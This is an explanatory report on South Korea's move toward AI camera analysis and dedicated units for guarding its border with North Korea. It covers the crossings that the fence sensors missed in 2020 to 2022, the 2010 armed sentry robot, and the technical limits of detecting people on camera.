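# South Korea's plan for AI-based border surveillance and dedicated border brigades

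## The border and how soldiers guard it

On 19 October 2026, South Korea's Army told a parliamentary audit that it will create units whose only task is to guard the line facing North Korea. It plans to set up the first two on 1 October 2027, as Hwang reported in *Army plans new GOP security units as border surveillance shifts toward AI* (2026). The units are part of a wider move from surveillance by soldiers to surveillance by cameras, sensors and artificial intelligence (AI), as the Army has fewer young men to call up.

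### The ground from north to south

The Korean War stopped in 1953 with an armistice, and no peace treaty has followed. The armistice fixed the Military Demarcation Line (MDL), which is the actual border. The MDL is an imaginary line joining 1,292 stakes between the Imjin River and the east coast, according to Asia Economy, a South Korean business daily. Each side drew back 2 km from the MDL, and the strip between them, about 250 km long and 4 km wide, is the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ). UN Command, the US-led command that administers the armistice, has authority over the southern half of the DMZ.

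The armistice bars armed troops from the demilitarized zone, but both Koreas station them there as "civil police" in guard posts (GPs), which are small fortresses of thick reinforced concrete. Until 2018, North Korea had about 160 GPs and South Korea about 60. Under a military agreement that September, each side demolished ten and left an eleventh standing but empty. North Korea abandoned the agreement in November 2023 and began to rebuild its posts. By March 2026, the South Korean military was planning to speed up the restoration of its own, according to Asia Economy's *Accelerated Restoration of Demolished GPs*.

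South Korea's main fence runs along the southern edge of the DMZ, 2 km from the MDL. The positions along it are called general outposts (GOPs), and together they form the GOP line. Ordinary infantry battalions guard this line, while reconnaissance companies take turns in the GPs ahead of it. The GPs and the GOP line are closely linked. In May 2020, North Korean bullets hit the wall of a GP. Asia Economy reported that the commander of the GOP battalion behind it gave the order to fire back five minutes after the GP's deputy commander found the first three bullet marks.

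English-language reporters often call GOPs "guard posts", which puts the troops in the wrong place. For instance, Financial News (2026) wrote of a "Guard Post (GOP)" force of 22,000, but those troops serve on the GOP line. If they were stationed in the South's GPs, of which there are about 50, each would hold some 440 soldiers.

The forward edge of the battle area (FEBA) consists of the defensive positions behind the fence, where combat units train and would fight. These units are responsible for stopping an army, since the fence can delay only a few people on foot.

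The Civilian Control Line runs up to 7 km south of the MDL in the west and up to 10 km in the east, and civilians need the military's permission to live or farm north of it. The Defence Ministry will move the line to an average of 6 km from the MDL starting in 2027 and ease restrictions on roughly 270 square kilometres of land, as Sinico reported in *South Korea to shrink security buffer zone to North Korea* (2026). Farmers had long asked for this, and Defence Minister Ahn Gyu-back also gave the shrinking number of soldiers as a reason.

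### Units and conscripts

A battalion has several hundred soldiers. A few battalions make up a brigade, a few brigades a division, and a few divisions a corps. Yang writes in *Three Reasons Why the Eastern Front Could Be Breached Again* that a front-line unit, evidently a division, has about 12,000 troops and usually watches 25 to 40 km. The 22nd Infantry Division, at the eastern end of the line, watches 30 km on land and 70 km of coast. The lowest level is the single outpost, which a lieutenant or a sergeant commands.

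Most of the soldiers at the fence are conscripts, led by career officers and sergeants. Military service is compulsory for young South Korean men and lasts 18 months, according to The Korea Times' *In a country where every man is drafted*. Basic training and leave take up part of that time, so a conscript sent to the GOP line has perhaps a little over a year to learn his stretch of fence before his service ends.

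The GOP line has 22,000 troops along 250 km, an average of 88 per kilometre. That figure includes cooks, drivers and off-duty soldiers, so far fewer are watching any one kilometre at night.

### A day and a night on the GOP line

For the armistice's 70th anniversary, the Korea Defense Daily, a military newspaper, sent reporters to the front-line divisions. Stripes Korea published their articles in English as *70 years of the Korean Armistice Agreement*. The articles are admiring, as one would expect from a military newspaper, but they describe the soldiers' routine well.

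Soldiers walk the fence every day to check it. This is hard work in the mountains of Inje, where the 12th Infantry Division guards the line. Stripes Korea counted 7,446 steps in one company's sector, and soldiers climb and descend each of them because the inspection is a round trip. The company commander had split the route in half and had his men patrol the halves in turn. Vehicles cannot reach some posts there, so supplies go up by monorail. When the reporter reached a neighbouring company on an 890 m hill at noon, the fog was too thick for sentries or ordinary cameras to see through, and soldiers said clear days were the exception.

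Sentries stand watch in shifts. Stripes Korea reports that during the changeover at a 1st Infantry Division outpost near Paju, one soldier guards the entrance while the others check binoculars and other equipment and report anything unusual. After dark, lamps light the fence and patrols go out with night-vision goggles. In the 5th Infantry Division's sector, a patrol takes just under an hour to cover a section of 2 to 2.5 km.

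Other soldiers spend their shift indoors, in control rooms that receive pictures and alerts from surveillance equipment. According to Asia Economy, the GOP line has cameras at intervals of several hundred metres and fibre-optic sensors along the wire, supplemented by radar and thermal cameras. Asia Economy's *Army 23rd Security Brigade Maintains 24-Hour Vigilance with Advanced Equipment* describes a control room on the east coast, where soldiers watch 10 km of shore on about ten monitors instead of standing at posts by the water. Control rooms on the GOP line work in much the same way.

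When something presses on a fence sensor, an alert goes out and soldiers go to inspect the spot in person, Kim reported from Yeoncheon in *Advanced tech brings changes to military units on inter-Korean border*. The quick-reaction team, a small group that waits armed and dressed for such calls, does this work. Its response time depends on the terrain. One company of the 12th Division needed at least 30 minutes to reach the fence on foot, and about 15 after it received mountain vehicles. Someone walking at 4 km an hour covers a kilometre in those 15 minutes, so the soldiers in the control room have to keep the person in view after the first alert. A private in the 5th Division said of the cameras, "Even if the camera catches it, it's our job to resolve the situation."

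The equipment also needs more soldiers when it breaks. In the 28th Infantry Division, guards had to stand at the faulty stretch until technicians fixed it. The wait for help used to be an hour to an hour and a half, but it fell to 5 to 20 minutes after the division moved a repair team up to the GOP line, Stripes Korea reported. Repair teams and the guards who cover for broken cameras reduce the number of troops that sensors save.

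What soldiers actually do at the border can also fall well short of what a military newspaper describes. In July 2026, the military decided to inspect every Army corps around Seoul and in the border areas after front-line posts were found operating without live ammunition, according to The Korea Times' *Military to inspect all Army corps* (2026).

### Taking turns on the fence

The brigades of a front-line division currently take turns guarding the fence on the GOP line. When a brigade finishes its turn, it hands over to another and returns to the FEBA. The Army complains that guard duty takes time away from training. Hwang writes that with dedicated guards, the combat units in the FEBA could concentrate on preparing for war.

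Guarding the fence limits a brigade's training for war, though Hwang reports no figure for the loss. A brigade prepares for war by moving as a whole, with its infantry, mortars and artillery practising together. On the fence, its soldiers are spread across dozens of small posts on a ridge, and many are asleep after a night shift. They still train there, but in exercises too small to teach a brigade to fight as one. Mortar crews of the 28th Division practise running 150 m to their guns and are in position about two minutes after the alarm. At a 7th Infantry Division outpost, Stripes Korea watched soldiers rehearse the arrival of a defector. If a division rotates three brigades and keeps one on the fence, each spends a third of its time there, or two thirds if the division needs two on the fence.

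Some divisions have had no spare brigade to send off for training. In February 2021, the 22nd Division was watching its land border and coast with three brigades and had no reserve brigade, according to *A North Korean Defector Was Caught on Surveillance Cameras 10 Times*, an article in the Seoul daily Kyunghyang Shinmun (경향신문).

Rotation lets every brigade get to know the ground in front of the positions it would have to defend. But each handover also brings in soldiers who do not yet know where fog gathers or which cameras work poorly in rain, and many of them will leave the Army within a year.

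### What the guards watch for

The Ministry of National Defense's *2018 Defense White Paper* cites infiltration and provocations as the reasons for the military's posture in the border areas. Guards on the GOP line must prepare for at least four kinds of event, and a surveillance system that detects one well may be of little use against another.

A defector is usually alone and on foot, and sooner or later wants South Korean soldiers to find him. One who crossed in 2012 knocked on the window of a general outpost (GOP) barracks. The guards need a system that detects a single person in the dark early enough for them to meet him at the fence.

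An infiltrator, meaning a North Korean agent or commando sent to cross unseen, is just as small a target and tries to stay hidden. He may have studied the fence beforehand and will look for the one washed-out bank or dead camera, so surveillance that works well on average may still miss him. The guards also need people who can deal with him once they find him, and the 1st Division's scouts practise close-range shooting for such encounters inside the DMZ.

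Raids and other provocations may never touch the fence. The shots of May 2020 hit a guard post well north of it. In October 2026 members of parliament questioned two ministers about North Korean mines found south of the border, as Hwang reported in *Audit grills unification, defense ministers over North Korean mine explosions in DMZ* (2026). Fence sensors don't help in such cases. The guards need cameras that can see far into the DMZ, over wooded hills, and recordings good enough to establish afterwards who did what.

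In an invasion, the difficulty would be getting warning before the attackers reached the DMZ and keeping cables, power and control rooms working under artillery fire. The attack itself would be easy to recognise without software. In *미래 안보환경을 고려한 육군 부대개편 추진방안*, a study of Army reorganisation for the Asan Institute, a Seoul think tank, 강 and 차 (2022) consider a mass assault on the heavily defended armistice line unlikely at the start of a war and expect covert attacks on key points all over the South. If they are right, the fence matters mainly against small groups that come by land.

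### False alarms and missed detections

A surveillance system can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is an alert when there is no intruder. A missed detection occurs when the system, or the soldier watching it, does not report an intruder.

Yang explains in *15.9km of Frontline Science-based Surveillance Network Not Restored* that the sensors on the fence react when people or animals touch the wire, so a deer can set one off. A simple sensor might measure how hard something pulls at the wire and send an alert when the reading *S* is above a threshold *t*. Wind would give low readings, a person climbing in a hurry would give high ones, and a deer or a careful climber would fall in between. The false-alarm rate is the probability that *S* is above *t* when no intruder is there. The missed-detection rate is the probability that *S* is at or below *t* when one is. Raising *t* reduces false alarms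 but misses more intruders, and lowering it does the opposite. As long as the readings with and without an intruder overlap, no threshold eliminates both errors.

False alarms and missed intrusions can both fall only if the signals from intruders overlap less with those from harmless causes. That takes a better sensor or a second kind of evidence, such as a picture of whatever is at the fence. AI video analysis uses such pictures. The software finds moving objects in camera footage and classifies them, for example as a person or an animal. South Korea's arms procurement agency, the Defense Acquisition Program Administration (DAPA), expects it to ease the work of front-line troops by reducing false alarms, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea to strengthen border surveillance with AI technology*.

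Even a good system will produce mostly false alarms, because intruders are rare. As an invented example, suppose the sensors in one sector detect 200 harmless movements a night, the system wrongly reports 1 percent of them, and one intruder comes every three years. The soldiers there would get two false alarms a night, or about 2,190 for each real intruder, and most conscripts would finish their service without seeing one.

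A soldier might stop taking the alerts seriously, and ignoring even one can make the sensors' detection useless. In February 2021, cameras on the east coast detected a North Korean man ten times after he swam ashore. The monitor in the situation room raised the alarm twice, but the soldier on watch did not act on either alarm. 경향신문 reported that the Joint Chiefs of Staff attributed this to negligence.

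## Cameras and sensors on the fence, and the crossings they missed, 2010 to 2022

### An armed robot at a guard post

In June 2010 the South Korean military set up a robot with a machine gun at a guard post in the central section of the DMZ. Agence France-Presse's *S. Korea Deploys Sentry Robot Along N. Korea Border* (2010) gives its price as 400 million won, about $330,000 at the time. A defence ministry spokesman confirmed that the military was testing such robots along the border but declined to give details.

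A group of South Korean companies led by Samsung Techwin developed the robot, the SGR-A1. According to Army Technology, it used heat and motion detectors to find possible intruders, alerted a command centre, and could fire a machine gun or a 40 mm automatic grenade launcher. *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone* (Kumagai, 2007) describes a low-light camera and pattern-recognition software that distinguished people from animals and other objects. DAPA now expects AI video analysis to do much the same.

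Reports conflicted on whether the robot could fire without a human order. Army Technology wrote that an operator could order it to open fire, while others wrote that it could engage a target by itself. Samsung Techwin denied that it could, saying that a person had to engage a key before pressing the fire button. Its spokesman Huh Kwang-hak said in 2010 that the robots watched automatically but could not fire automatically. Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, compared these statements and concluded that outsiders could not be sure, since neither the company nor South Korea could admit to an autonomous gun if they had one. That makes the denials less credible, but it is not evidence that the robot could fire on its own.

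Stilwell, an editor at the military site We Are The Mighty, also quotes Huh as saying that human soldiers easily fall asleep or lose concentration over time, and that the robots do not.

It is unclear how the trial ended, but the Army evidently did not put armed robots all along the fence. Journalists describing the border equipment in 2020 listed cameras, thermal devices and sensors, but no guns.

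### The knock in 2012 and the system built afterwards

In October 2012 a North Korean soldier crossed the border in the 22nd Infantry Division's sector and reached a general outpost, where, according to Yang's *Deployment of Inspection Team Related to Vietnam on the Eastern Front*, he knocked on the door to say that he wanted to defect. The soldiers inside evidently did not know he was there until he knocked. The military dismissed the division, regiment and battalion commanders, and promised to adjust its surveillance equipment and add more to reduce blind spots near the fence.

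The Army's network of cameras, fence sensors and control rooms, which it calls the scientific border system, dates from 2015, according to the BBC's *North Korea defectors*. When something presses on or cuts an optical cable on the fence, the light in the cable changes and a detector sets off an alarm. Short-range and mid-range cameras cover the same ground. Thermal observation devices, which detect body heat and so work in the dark, cover areas further into the DMZ. A server stores the footage.

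When a fence sensor sets off an alarm, a soldier in the control room is supposed to check the cameras for that stretch and judge what touched the fence. A quick-reaction team on five-minute standby then goes to the spot and looks for damage or tracks, while the control room can play back footage from the minute of the alarm. If anyone finds signs of a person, the battalion reports to its superiors and more troops begin a search. An intruder gets through if the sensor does not go off, if someone misjudges the alarm or the picture, or if the patrol arrives too late or finds nothing.

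News reports often say that cameras "caught" or "detected" a person, which means only that he appeared in the footage. Nobody learns of it that night unless the system raises an alarm or a soldier is watching the right monitor.

Yang reports that heavy rains in 2020 washed away or damaged 15.9 km of optical cable, roughly 6 percent of the length of the line. The longest affected stretches were 4.9 km in Yeoncheon and 4.6 km in Hwacheon. The rains also knocked out cameras in four counties.

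### November 2020: the fence sensor stays silent

On 3 November 2020 a North Korean man in his late twenties climbed over the GOP fence in Goseong, the county at the eastern end of the line, again in the 22nd Division's sector. Global News puts the fence's height at three metres. Soldiers captured him the next day, about 14 hours later, as Lim reports in *Ahn Cheol-soo*. The man said he had been a gymnast, and according to South Korean media the authorities had him jump several times to check the claim.

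An inspection of the fence showed that the man had pressed it down, which should have set off an alarm, but the optical cable gave none. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the military's top operational command, sent an inspection team and spent about three weeks investigating. They blamed loose screws in the sensors, the BBC reported.

Kim's *S. Korean military finds vulnerabilities in inter-Korean border surveillance system* describes the military as less sure of the finding. An official at the Joint Chiefs said that the man's climb might not have put enough weight on the sensors to register. The other possibility was a malfunction, which a military official attributed to more than five years of high winds and bad weather rather than to faulty parts. The two reports are compatible if the weather loosened the screws. The uncertainty matters because a repair team can fix a loose screw, but the Army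 needs a different sensor if one in good order can miss a climber.

Either explanation accounts for the missing alarm but not for the 14 hours. Yang reports that soldiers watched the man in real time on a thermal observation device as he climbed the fence, and that the inspection team was also to find out why troops set off late. If so, soldiers detected the man without the sensor, and the military lost the benefit of that detection during the search. The published findings cover the sensor in much more detail than the search.

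Ahn Cheol-soo, then the leader of the small opposition People's Party, said that the military had been completely unaware of the crossing and that its advanced surveillance system was useless. The thermal sighting contradicts the first claim. His question about what would have happened if armed men had crossed is harder to dismiss. The gymnast wanted to live in the South and did no harm during his 14 hours there, but a commando could have travelled far in that time.

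The military said that it would inspect every detector along the border, install improved versions and train soldiers better in maintenance.

### February 2021: ten pictures and two alarms

Three months later, a man swam around the end of the fence. He entered the water at about 7 p.m. on 15 February 2021 and came ashore near the Unification Observatory in Goseong at about 1:05 a.m. the next day. An officer of the Joint Chiefs thought that a padded jacket under the diving suit had kept the man warm and afloat, and that the current had helped him swim south (WRVO, 2021).

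Yang's *Swimmer's Defection Spotted 10 Times but Missed 8 Times* breaks down the ten sightings by camera system. Four coastal cameras recorded the man five times between 1:05 and 1:38 a.m., and the system sounded an alarm twice. Soldiers busy with other tasks missed both alarms, according to Daum News' *Cameras caught visitor from North, soldiers took longer*. Sometime between 1:40 and 1:50, he passed under the coastal fence through a drain and followed the coast road south.

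No camera recorded him for the next two and a half hours. Between 4:12 and 4:14, cameras on a fence inside the restricted area recorded him three times. Daum News reports that the Navy ran these cameras and that they triggered no alarm. At 4:16 he appeared on the cameras at the Jejin checkpoint on the Civilian Control Line, and a soldier finally noticed him.

The response was slow too. The unit took 31 minutes to send word through the military's alert network, and the division commander learned of it three minutes later. Troops caught the man at about 7:27 a.m., more than six hours after he landed, according to The Korea Times' *North Korean man caught on CCTV cameras 10 times* (2021).

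The Joint Chiefs found that the soldiers on duty had not followed procedures and the troops at the checkpoint had not followed the manual for such situations. They also found that the unit had not known about the drain, which builders had installed during work on a coastal railway. It was one of three missing from the unit's list. Its barrier had corroded, and the Joint Chiefs believed the damage predated the crossing.

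A defector had already used a drain to return to the North in July 2020, on Ganghwa Island at the western end of the border. The authorities then ordered every border unit to check the barriers in its drains by August, but Daum News reports that the 22nd Division did not carry out the inspection. A source at the Joint Chiefs said that soldiers did not patrol the area because the drains were hidden and there might be landmines. A former soldier who knew the area replied that it had no undiscovered mines and that the military was in effect admitting negligence.

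The fence had a hole that no sensor covered, and the later errors occurred throughout the system. The coastal cameras worked as intended at least twice, but the soldiers ignored them. The fence cameras had the man in view three times without raising an alarm, so a soldier could have spotted him only by looking at the right monitor during those two minutes. After a soldier recognised the man, troops took three more hours to catch him in an area they controlled.

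### 1 January 2022: an alarm, a patrol and a wrong clock

In the third crossing, a man went from south to north. The military believes he was the gymnast from the November 2020 crossing, who had since worked as a cleaner in the South. According to Associated Press (2022), a defector-turned-scholar in Seoul said that colleagues had bullied the man and that he had talked about going back.

Daum News' *N. Korean man redefected unnoticed although military cameras spotted him 5 times* sets out the Joint Chiefs' timeline. At 12:51 p.m. on 1 January 2022, soldiers saw the man on a camera near the Civilian Control Line and sent him a warning message, but did nothing more. At 6:36 p.m. he climbed the general outpost (GOP) fence in the 22nd Division's sector, and an alarm sounded. Three cameras at the outpost recorded him five times.

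This time the fence equipment worked. Six soldiers, including the platoon leader, checked the fence for damage and reported nothing abnormal, as Yang recounts in *This Man Was Able to Defect to North Korea*. They missed footprints in the snow and down from the man's coat on top of the wire, according to *RoK Response to DMZ Crosser Revealed as Boondoogle*, a DMZ War blog post on the interim findings.

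The soldier at the monitors had not recognised the man on the live picture either. The Joint Chiefs attributed this to a very blurry image and blind spots in the cameras' coverage. The control room then replayed the footage, but the clock on the storage server was about four minutes off. Soldiers were supposed to synchronise the clocks twice a day and had not done so properly. When they called up the time of the alarm, they saw footage from the wrong time. A man can get over a fence and into the reeds in far less than four minutes, so the footage they watched showed only an empty fence.

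The head of the battalion's control room then closed the case on his own authority, without reporting it to the battalion commander or any higher command.

At 9:17 p.m., two hours and 41 minutes after the alarm, a thermal observation device detected the man inside the DMZ near a guard post. The battalion commander mistook him for a North Korean heading south. Troops can wait for a defector to reach them, but this man was walking away. The military confirmed at 10:49 p.m. that he was north of the Military Demarcation Line.

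General Won In-choul, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, apologised to lawmakers. President Moon Jae-in called the failure "grave" and ordered a special inspection of the whole military's security posture.

### Was human attention the weak point?

Much of the blame fell on the soldiers. The Joint Chiefs pointed to broken procedures in February 2021, and Daum News' editorial on the January 2022 crossing, *Collapsed discipline* (2022), made the same complaint in its title. If the cameras and sensors detect intruders but soldiers miss the alerts, then software, which is not subject to boredom, should fix most of the problem. Huh made that argument for the sentry robot in 2010.

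| | November 2020 | February 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm as he crossed the fence or shore | None | Two, both missed | Yes, and a patrol went out |
| On camera before anyone recognised an intruder | Seen on a thermal device at the fence | Eight times | Five times |
| Delay before recognition | Little or none, if Yang is right | 3 h 11 min | 2 h 41 min |
| Outcome | Captured after about 14 h | Captured after 6 h 22 min | In North Korea after about 4 h 13 min |

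The two alarms of February 2021 are the best evidence for the argument. The system flagged a real intruder within half an hour of his landing, but nobody looked. If a soldier had checked the monitor, troops could have met the man on the beach or at the coastal fence.

Inattention explains the other crossings less well. In November 2020 the fault lay with the sensor rather than the human observer. In January 2022 soldiers responded to the alarm and checked the recording, which an inattentive crew would have been unlikely to do, but they searched the fence badly and played the wrong minutes. The battalion commander was also paying attention at 9:17 p.m., but he drew the wrong conclusion about where the man was going.

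A soldier can miss a crossing because he isn't looking or because he misjudges what he sees. When the defector left Ganghwa Island in July 2020, military equipment recorded him seven times, but the sentries took him for debris floating in the river, according to Yang's *Captured 7 Times on Military Surveillance Equipment During Defection to North Korea*. A more alert sentry with the same poor picture might have made the same mistake. The sentries needed a sharper image, or software that could tell a swimmer from driftwood.

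The counts of ten, five and seven sightings overstate how well detection worked. The swimmer appeared on camera eight times before a soldier recognised him, and the system raised an alarm only twice. For the other sightings, the Army relied on a soldier to spot one small figure among many monitors at night, which is unreliable even when the soldier is conscientious.

Poor equipment can also make soldiers inattentive. Asia Economy reported that a defence ministry team inspected the 22nd Division in March 2021 and found frequent false alarms, which it attributed to the age of the surveillance system. The team's figures are not public, so it is unclear how many false alarms a soldier in that control room heard on an ordinary night. The Joint Chiefs correctly called the missed alarms a breach of procedure, but frequent false alarms probably made the breach more likely.

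Attention was therefore one of several weak points. Better software could have helped spot the swimmer on camera and perhaps the person in the blurry images of January 2022. It would not have put the missing drain on the unit's list or made the control room chief report the alarm. More automation would have made the clock error worse if the software had relied on the same clock.

These cases also cannot show how often the system misses people. Calculating that rate would require knowing how many people tried to cross, including those whom soldiers met at the fence and any whom nobody noticed. The Joint Chiefs investigated only the failures that came to light. Crossings of the DMZ are also rare. About 34,000 North Koreans had come to the South since the late 1990s, Associated Press reported in 2022, but very few of them walked across the DMZ.

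All three failures and the 2012 "knock" defection happened in the 22nd Division's sector. The 22nd was the only division guarding both a land border and a coast, and the Kyunghyang Shinmun reported that its area was twice that of other GOP divisions. These cases may reflect the problems of one overstretched division more than those of the GOP line as a whole.

### Dismissals, more soldiers and a decision to try AI

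On 4 March 2021 the defence ministry announced personnel actions against 24 people over the swimmer's crossing. It dismissed the 22nd Division's commander, identified as Major General Pyo Chang-soo in NK News' *South Korea to install AI system at border after security breach embarrassment*. A brigade commander, the current and former battalion commanders and the head of a joint operations office on the east coast went before a disciplinary committee. The Ground Operations Command was to deal with 18 others, reportedly including one enlisted soldier. The corps commander received a written warning.

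Critics inside and outside the military called the punishments inconsistent, Yang writes in *Why Has the Disciplinary Severity for 'Swimming Defection' Changed*. A corps commander had lost his post after a small North Korean boat reached the port of Samcheok unstopped in June 2019. A ministry official answered that the 2019 commander had known of negligence in his division and had left thermal devices off during the day because he thought infiltration unlikely.

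Dismissals had also followed the "knocking" defection of 2012, and the same division later had three more failures. The Joint Chiefs also pledged to tighten discipline, use the surveillance system better and inspect every drain. 경향신문 noted that they had announced the same measures after the crossings of July and November 2020.

On 15 April 2021 the ministry went further and decided to rebuild the 22nd Division's surveillance system around AI. It planned a pilot that year in the places where the crossings had happened, and an extension to the whole division the next year. Officials predicted that the new system would learn from data, greatly reduce false alarms and make surveillance more accurate, but they had no trial results to show at that point.

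The ministry also sent more soldiers. Asia Economy reported that the division's reserve battalion would grow from about 40 people to about 500, partly because the division was taking over more coast from a neighbouring unit that the Army was disbanding. The ministry postponed disbanding the 8th Corps, the division's parent command, from December 2021 to mid-2023 so that the corps would remain in place while the new system was installed. In 2021, then, the ministry was not yet using AI as a reason to reduce the number of guards in this sector.

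### The 2021 trials

In mid-June 2021 DAPA announced trials of two surveillance systems at a combined cost of 2.8 billion won, about $2.5 million. One was a camera robot that runs along a rail, from the security company KI. The other was AI software for video and sound, from the surveillance company IVS.

Dominguez and Cazalet (2021) report DAPA's figures for the robot for the defence publisher Janes. It moves at 5 metres a second and can detect and track a 30 by 30 cm object at more than 1 km by day and more than 200 m at night. If it detects unusual movement, it can alert the control centre or sound a warning at the scene. The night range matters more for border guards, since the swimmer landed at one in the morning and the man who climbed the fence in January 2022 did so after sunset.

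According to Daum News' *Border to get robot cameras, AI monitoring*, the IVS software analyses sounds and the way objects move in camera footage, and alerts the control room when it recognises an intruder rather than an animal. DAPA said its detection would improve over time because it uses deep learning, in which software learns patterns from many examples. DAPA gave no false-alarm rate and no figure for how many people the software would miss.

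Both trials belonged to a fast-track scheme that DAPA had started in 2020. *A Study on the Selection Criteria for Target Project* (Choi and Byun, 2022) describes how it works. A new weapon or sensor normally takes five to ten years or more to reach the troops. Under the scheme, DAPA chooses a product that a company has already built and buys a few for a military unit to use for about six months. If the military finds the product useful, the Joint Chiefs can declare an urgent need for it. DAPA then runs a separate purchase. At the time, the company that had supplied the trial could not automatically receive the follow-up contract, so a successful trial did not guarantee that the same product would be installed on the fence.

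Choi and Byun's project list assigns the AI system to the Army and the rail robot to the Navy and Marine Corps. Daum News had reported that the Army would receive both. If the list is right, the robot's trial may have had little to do with the GOP line.

The AI trial was due to start in October 2021 and last six months, and the robot trial was due to start in December. The crossing on 1 January 2022 fell within both planned periods, but accounts of it do not mention either system at that stretch of fence, so it does not count as a test of them.

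Results for the two systems are hard to find. *An Analysis of Operational Efficiency for the Rapid Demonstration Acquisition Project* (Bae, 2023) compared 14 fast-track projects, and neither border system was among them. The study included only projects that had finished their field evaluation, so the border systems' absence does not mean that they failed. But fast-track projects do not always succeed. DAPA judged five of the 14 highly suitable for military use, four suitable with some improvement, and five poor.

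On 22 February 2022, seven weeks after the New Year's Day crossing and before any result had been published, defence and science officials agreed to add radar and sound sensors to one front-line division's guard system and then gradually extend the upgrade to all outposts, Aju Daily reported. The 22nd Division's own system came later than planned. Defense Mirror had reported in April 2021 that the AI would cover the whole division by 2022, but DAPA held the switch-on ceremony for AI video analysis there on 3 January 2025, according to Defense Mirror's *South Korea Unveils AI-Powered Surveillance System for Army Border Security* (2025).

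## AI video analysis at the 22nd Division, 2022 to 2025

### Buying and installing the system

In 2022, DAPA began the project behind the January 2025 ceremony. It called the project a "minor performance improvement", and the new equipment went only to the 22nd Division's outposts and some coastal units, a small part of the front. Defense Mirror says the coastal units also belong to the 22nd Division, while Majumdar's *South Korea to install enhanced border surveillance systems* calls them undisclosed.

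DAPA tested cameras in the field in 2023 and signed a contract that November with S-1, a security company affiliated with Samsung. S-1 finished replacing the cameras and control systems in December 2024, about two years later than the defence ministry had planned. DAPA had picked software from another company, IVS, for its 2021 trial, and it is unclear whether that trial influenced the purchase.

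Defense Mirror describes the project as the military's first use of AI image analysis for guard duty, but whether it was the first depends on what counts as AI. *The Foundation of National Security Lies in Soldiers*, a column in Asia Business Daily, the English edition of Asia Economy, says the military had already installed a video-analysis server with "intelligent detection software" after the crossing of November 2020. The column doesn't explain how that software worked. Surveillance companies have sold simple motion triggers as "intelligent", so the older server may have flagged movement without distinguishing people from animals.

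### The ministry's roadmap of 2022

In the year DAPA began the project, the defence ministry also published a timetable for military AI as a whole in *6대 국방운영중점 추진계획*, a plan for the new government of President Yoon Suk-yeol. The timetable had three stages, based on how much of the work software would do.

- **Initial autonomy, until 2023.** Software recognises things, and the military uses it for surveillance and reconnaissance. The ministry put AI-assisted guarding of the GOP line and the coast here, together with a system that combines imagery from several sources.
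- **Semi-autonomy, until 2027.** Software recognises and judges. The examples are combat systems, such as unmanned vehicles and boats that operate alongside crewed ones.
- **Full autonomy, from 2028.** Software recognises, judges and decides. The ministry assigned this stage to command and control, including a system to support commanders' decisions.

The system at the 22nd Division fits the description of initial autonomy, because the software labels an object and a soldier decides what to do about it. But S-1 finished the work a year after that stage was due to end, and in only one division. The ministry set dates for its stages but no accuracy targets, so the military could move on to semi-autonomy without first showing that recognition works.

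The ministry's page *「Defense Innovation 4.0」Fostering Robust Armed Forces of AI Science and Technology* gives a different sequence for combined manned and unmanned systems: remote control, then a trial of automation, then wider semi-automation and full automation. It also lists the "demonstration and expansion of unmanned GOP security system" as a task, but does not define "unmanned". The term might cover a fence without sentries but with soldiers in the control rooms, or a much more automated system.

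### How a picture becomes an alert

DAPA has declined to give Janes more information about the new cameras, according to Majumdar. But it has named the main parts in public announcements, and such systems generally follow the same steps.

The first step is to get a usable picture at night. The 22nd Division's system has two kinds of infrared imaging, The Korea Times reported. A thermal camera measures the infrared radiation that objects give off, which depends mostly on their temperature, so a person appears as a bright shape against cold ground, with little detail. A short-wave infrared camera collects reflected light, as an ordinary camera does, but at wavelengths slightly too long for the eye to see. Unlike a thermal camera, it needs some moonlight, glow from the night sky or an infrared lamp, but it shows edges, clothing and equipment that a thermal picture blurs together.

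Next, the software looks for movement. It keeps a running estimate of what the empty scene looks like and compares each new frame with it. Where enough neighbouring pixels have changed, it groups them into one object and follows that object from frame to frame. This works well for a man walking across open snow. Wind causes problems because it moves branches. A man crawling very slowly is also hard to detect, because the software may gradually absorb him into its estimate of the empty scene. A panning camera makes the comparison even harder.

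A neural network, which engineers train on many pictures that people have labelled, then classifies the object by scoring it for each category, for example 0.7 for "person" and 0.2 for "animal". Whether the control room gets an alert depends on the threshold the engineers have set. Averaging the scores over several seconds of movement reduces the effect of a single bad frame, but the software may then miss a man who is visible for only a second as he crosses a gap between two bushes.

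Lee reported in *South Korean military to integrate AI in frontline surveillance* that, according to DAPA, the classification lets the system tell a person from wildlife. It does not establish which side the person comes from or what he wants. South Korean patrols and repair crews also work on the GOP line, so the soldier in the control room still has to compare each alert with the patrol schedule. In January 2022, the battalion commander could not have learned from a correct label which way the man in the DMZ was walking, although a track of the man's movements on a map might have shown it.

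The software can check alarms raised by other sensors, for example by classifying whatever is on camera when the fence cable reacts. This reduces false alarms but cannot detect anyone who gets past the first sensor without triggering it, as the gymnast did in November 2020. The software can also analyze all the footage continuously and raise its own alerts, which gives the Army a second chance to detect an intruder but adds a new source of false alarms.

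Civilian control rooms use software in the second way. A catalogue of South Korean smart-city technology (2023) describes a system that shows operators only footage in which the software has detected an event. The catalogue lists 50 cameras as a suitable load for one person and detection speeds up to 600 times faster than by eye, but it doesn't describe how the speed was measured. Another claimed benefit is steady performance when staff change, which would suit an army whose conscripts serve 18 months.

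If a border control room worked like this, though, nobody would watch the footage that the software had classified as empty. The soldier who spotted the swimmer at the checkpoint in February 2021 would have seen him only if the software had flagged the footage.

### Distance, fog and leaves

Accuracy depends heavily on how large a person appears in the picture. In 1958 John Johnson, a US Army scientist, worked out how much detail human observers need to recognise objects through imaging equipment. Converted to pixels, his rule gives an observer a 50% chance of noticing an object that is about two pixels across its narrow side, and a 50% chance of telling what kind of object it is at about eight pixels. Neural networks do not follow the rule exactly, but they also get too little information from objects that cover few pixels.

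In a hypothetical thermal camera image 640 pixels across, with a 10-degree field of view, a person half a metre wide would cover about nine pixels at 200 m, often enough to tell the person from a deer. The same person would cover fewer than four pixels at 500 m and just under two at 1 km, where almost no identifying detail would remain. A lens with a 2-degree view would make the person as large at 1 km as at 200 m, but it would cover only a fifth of the width. The Army would therefore need five times as many cameras, or a rotating camera that covers each spot a fifth of the time.

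The software also cannot reliably judge an object's size without its distance. A hare at 100 m can cover as many pixels as a man much further away. Radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light, would help. Aju Daily reported that the science ministry agreed in February 2022 to develop lidar for the border system, but accounts of S-1's installation mention only cameras and control systems.

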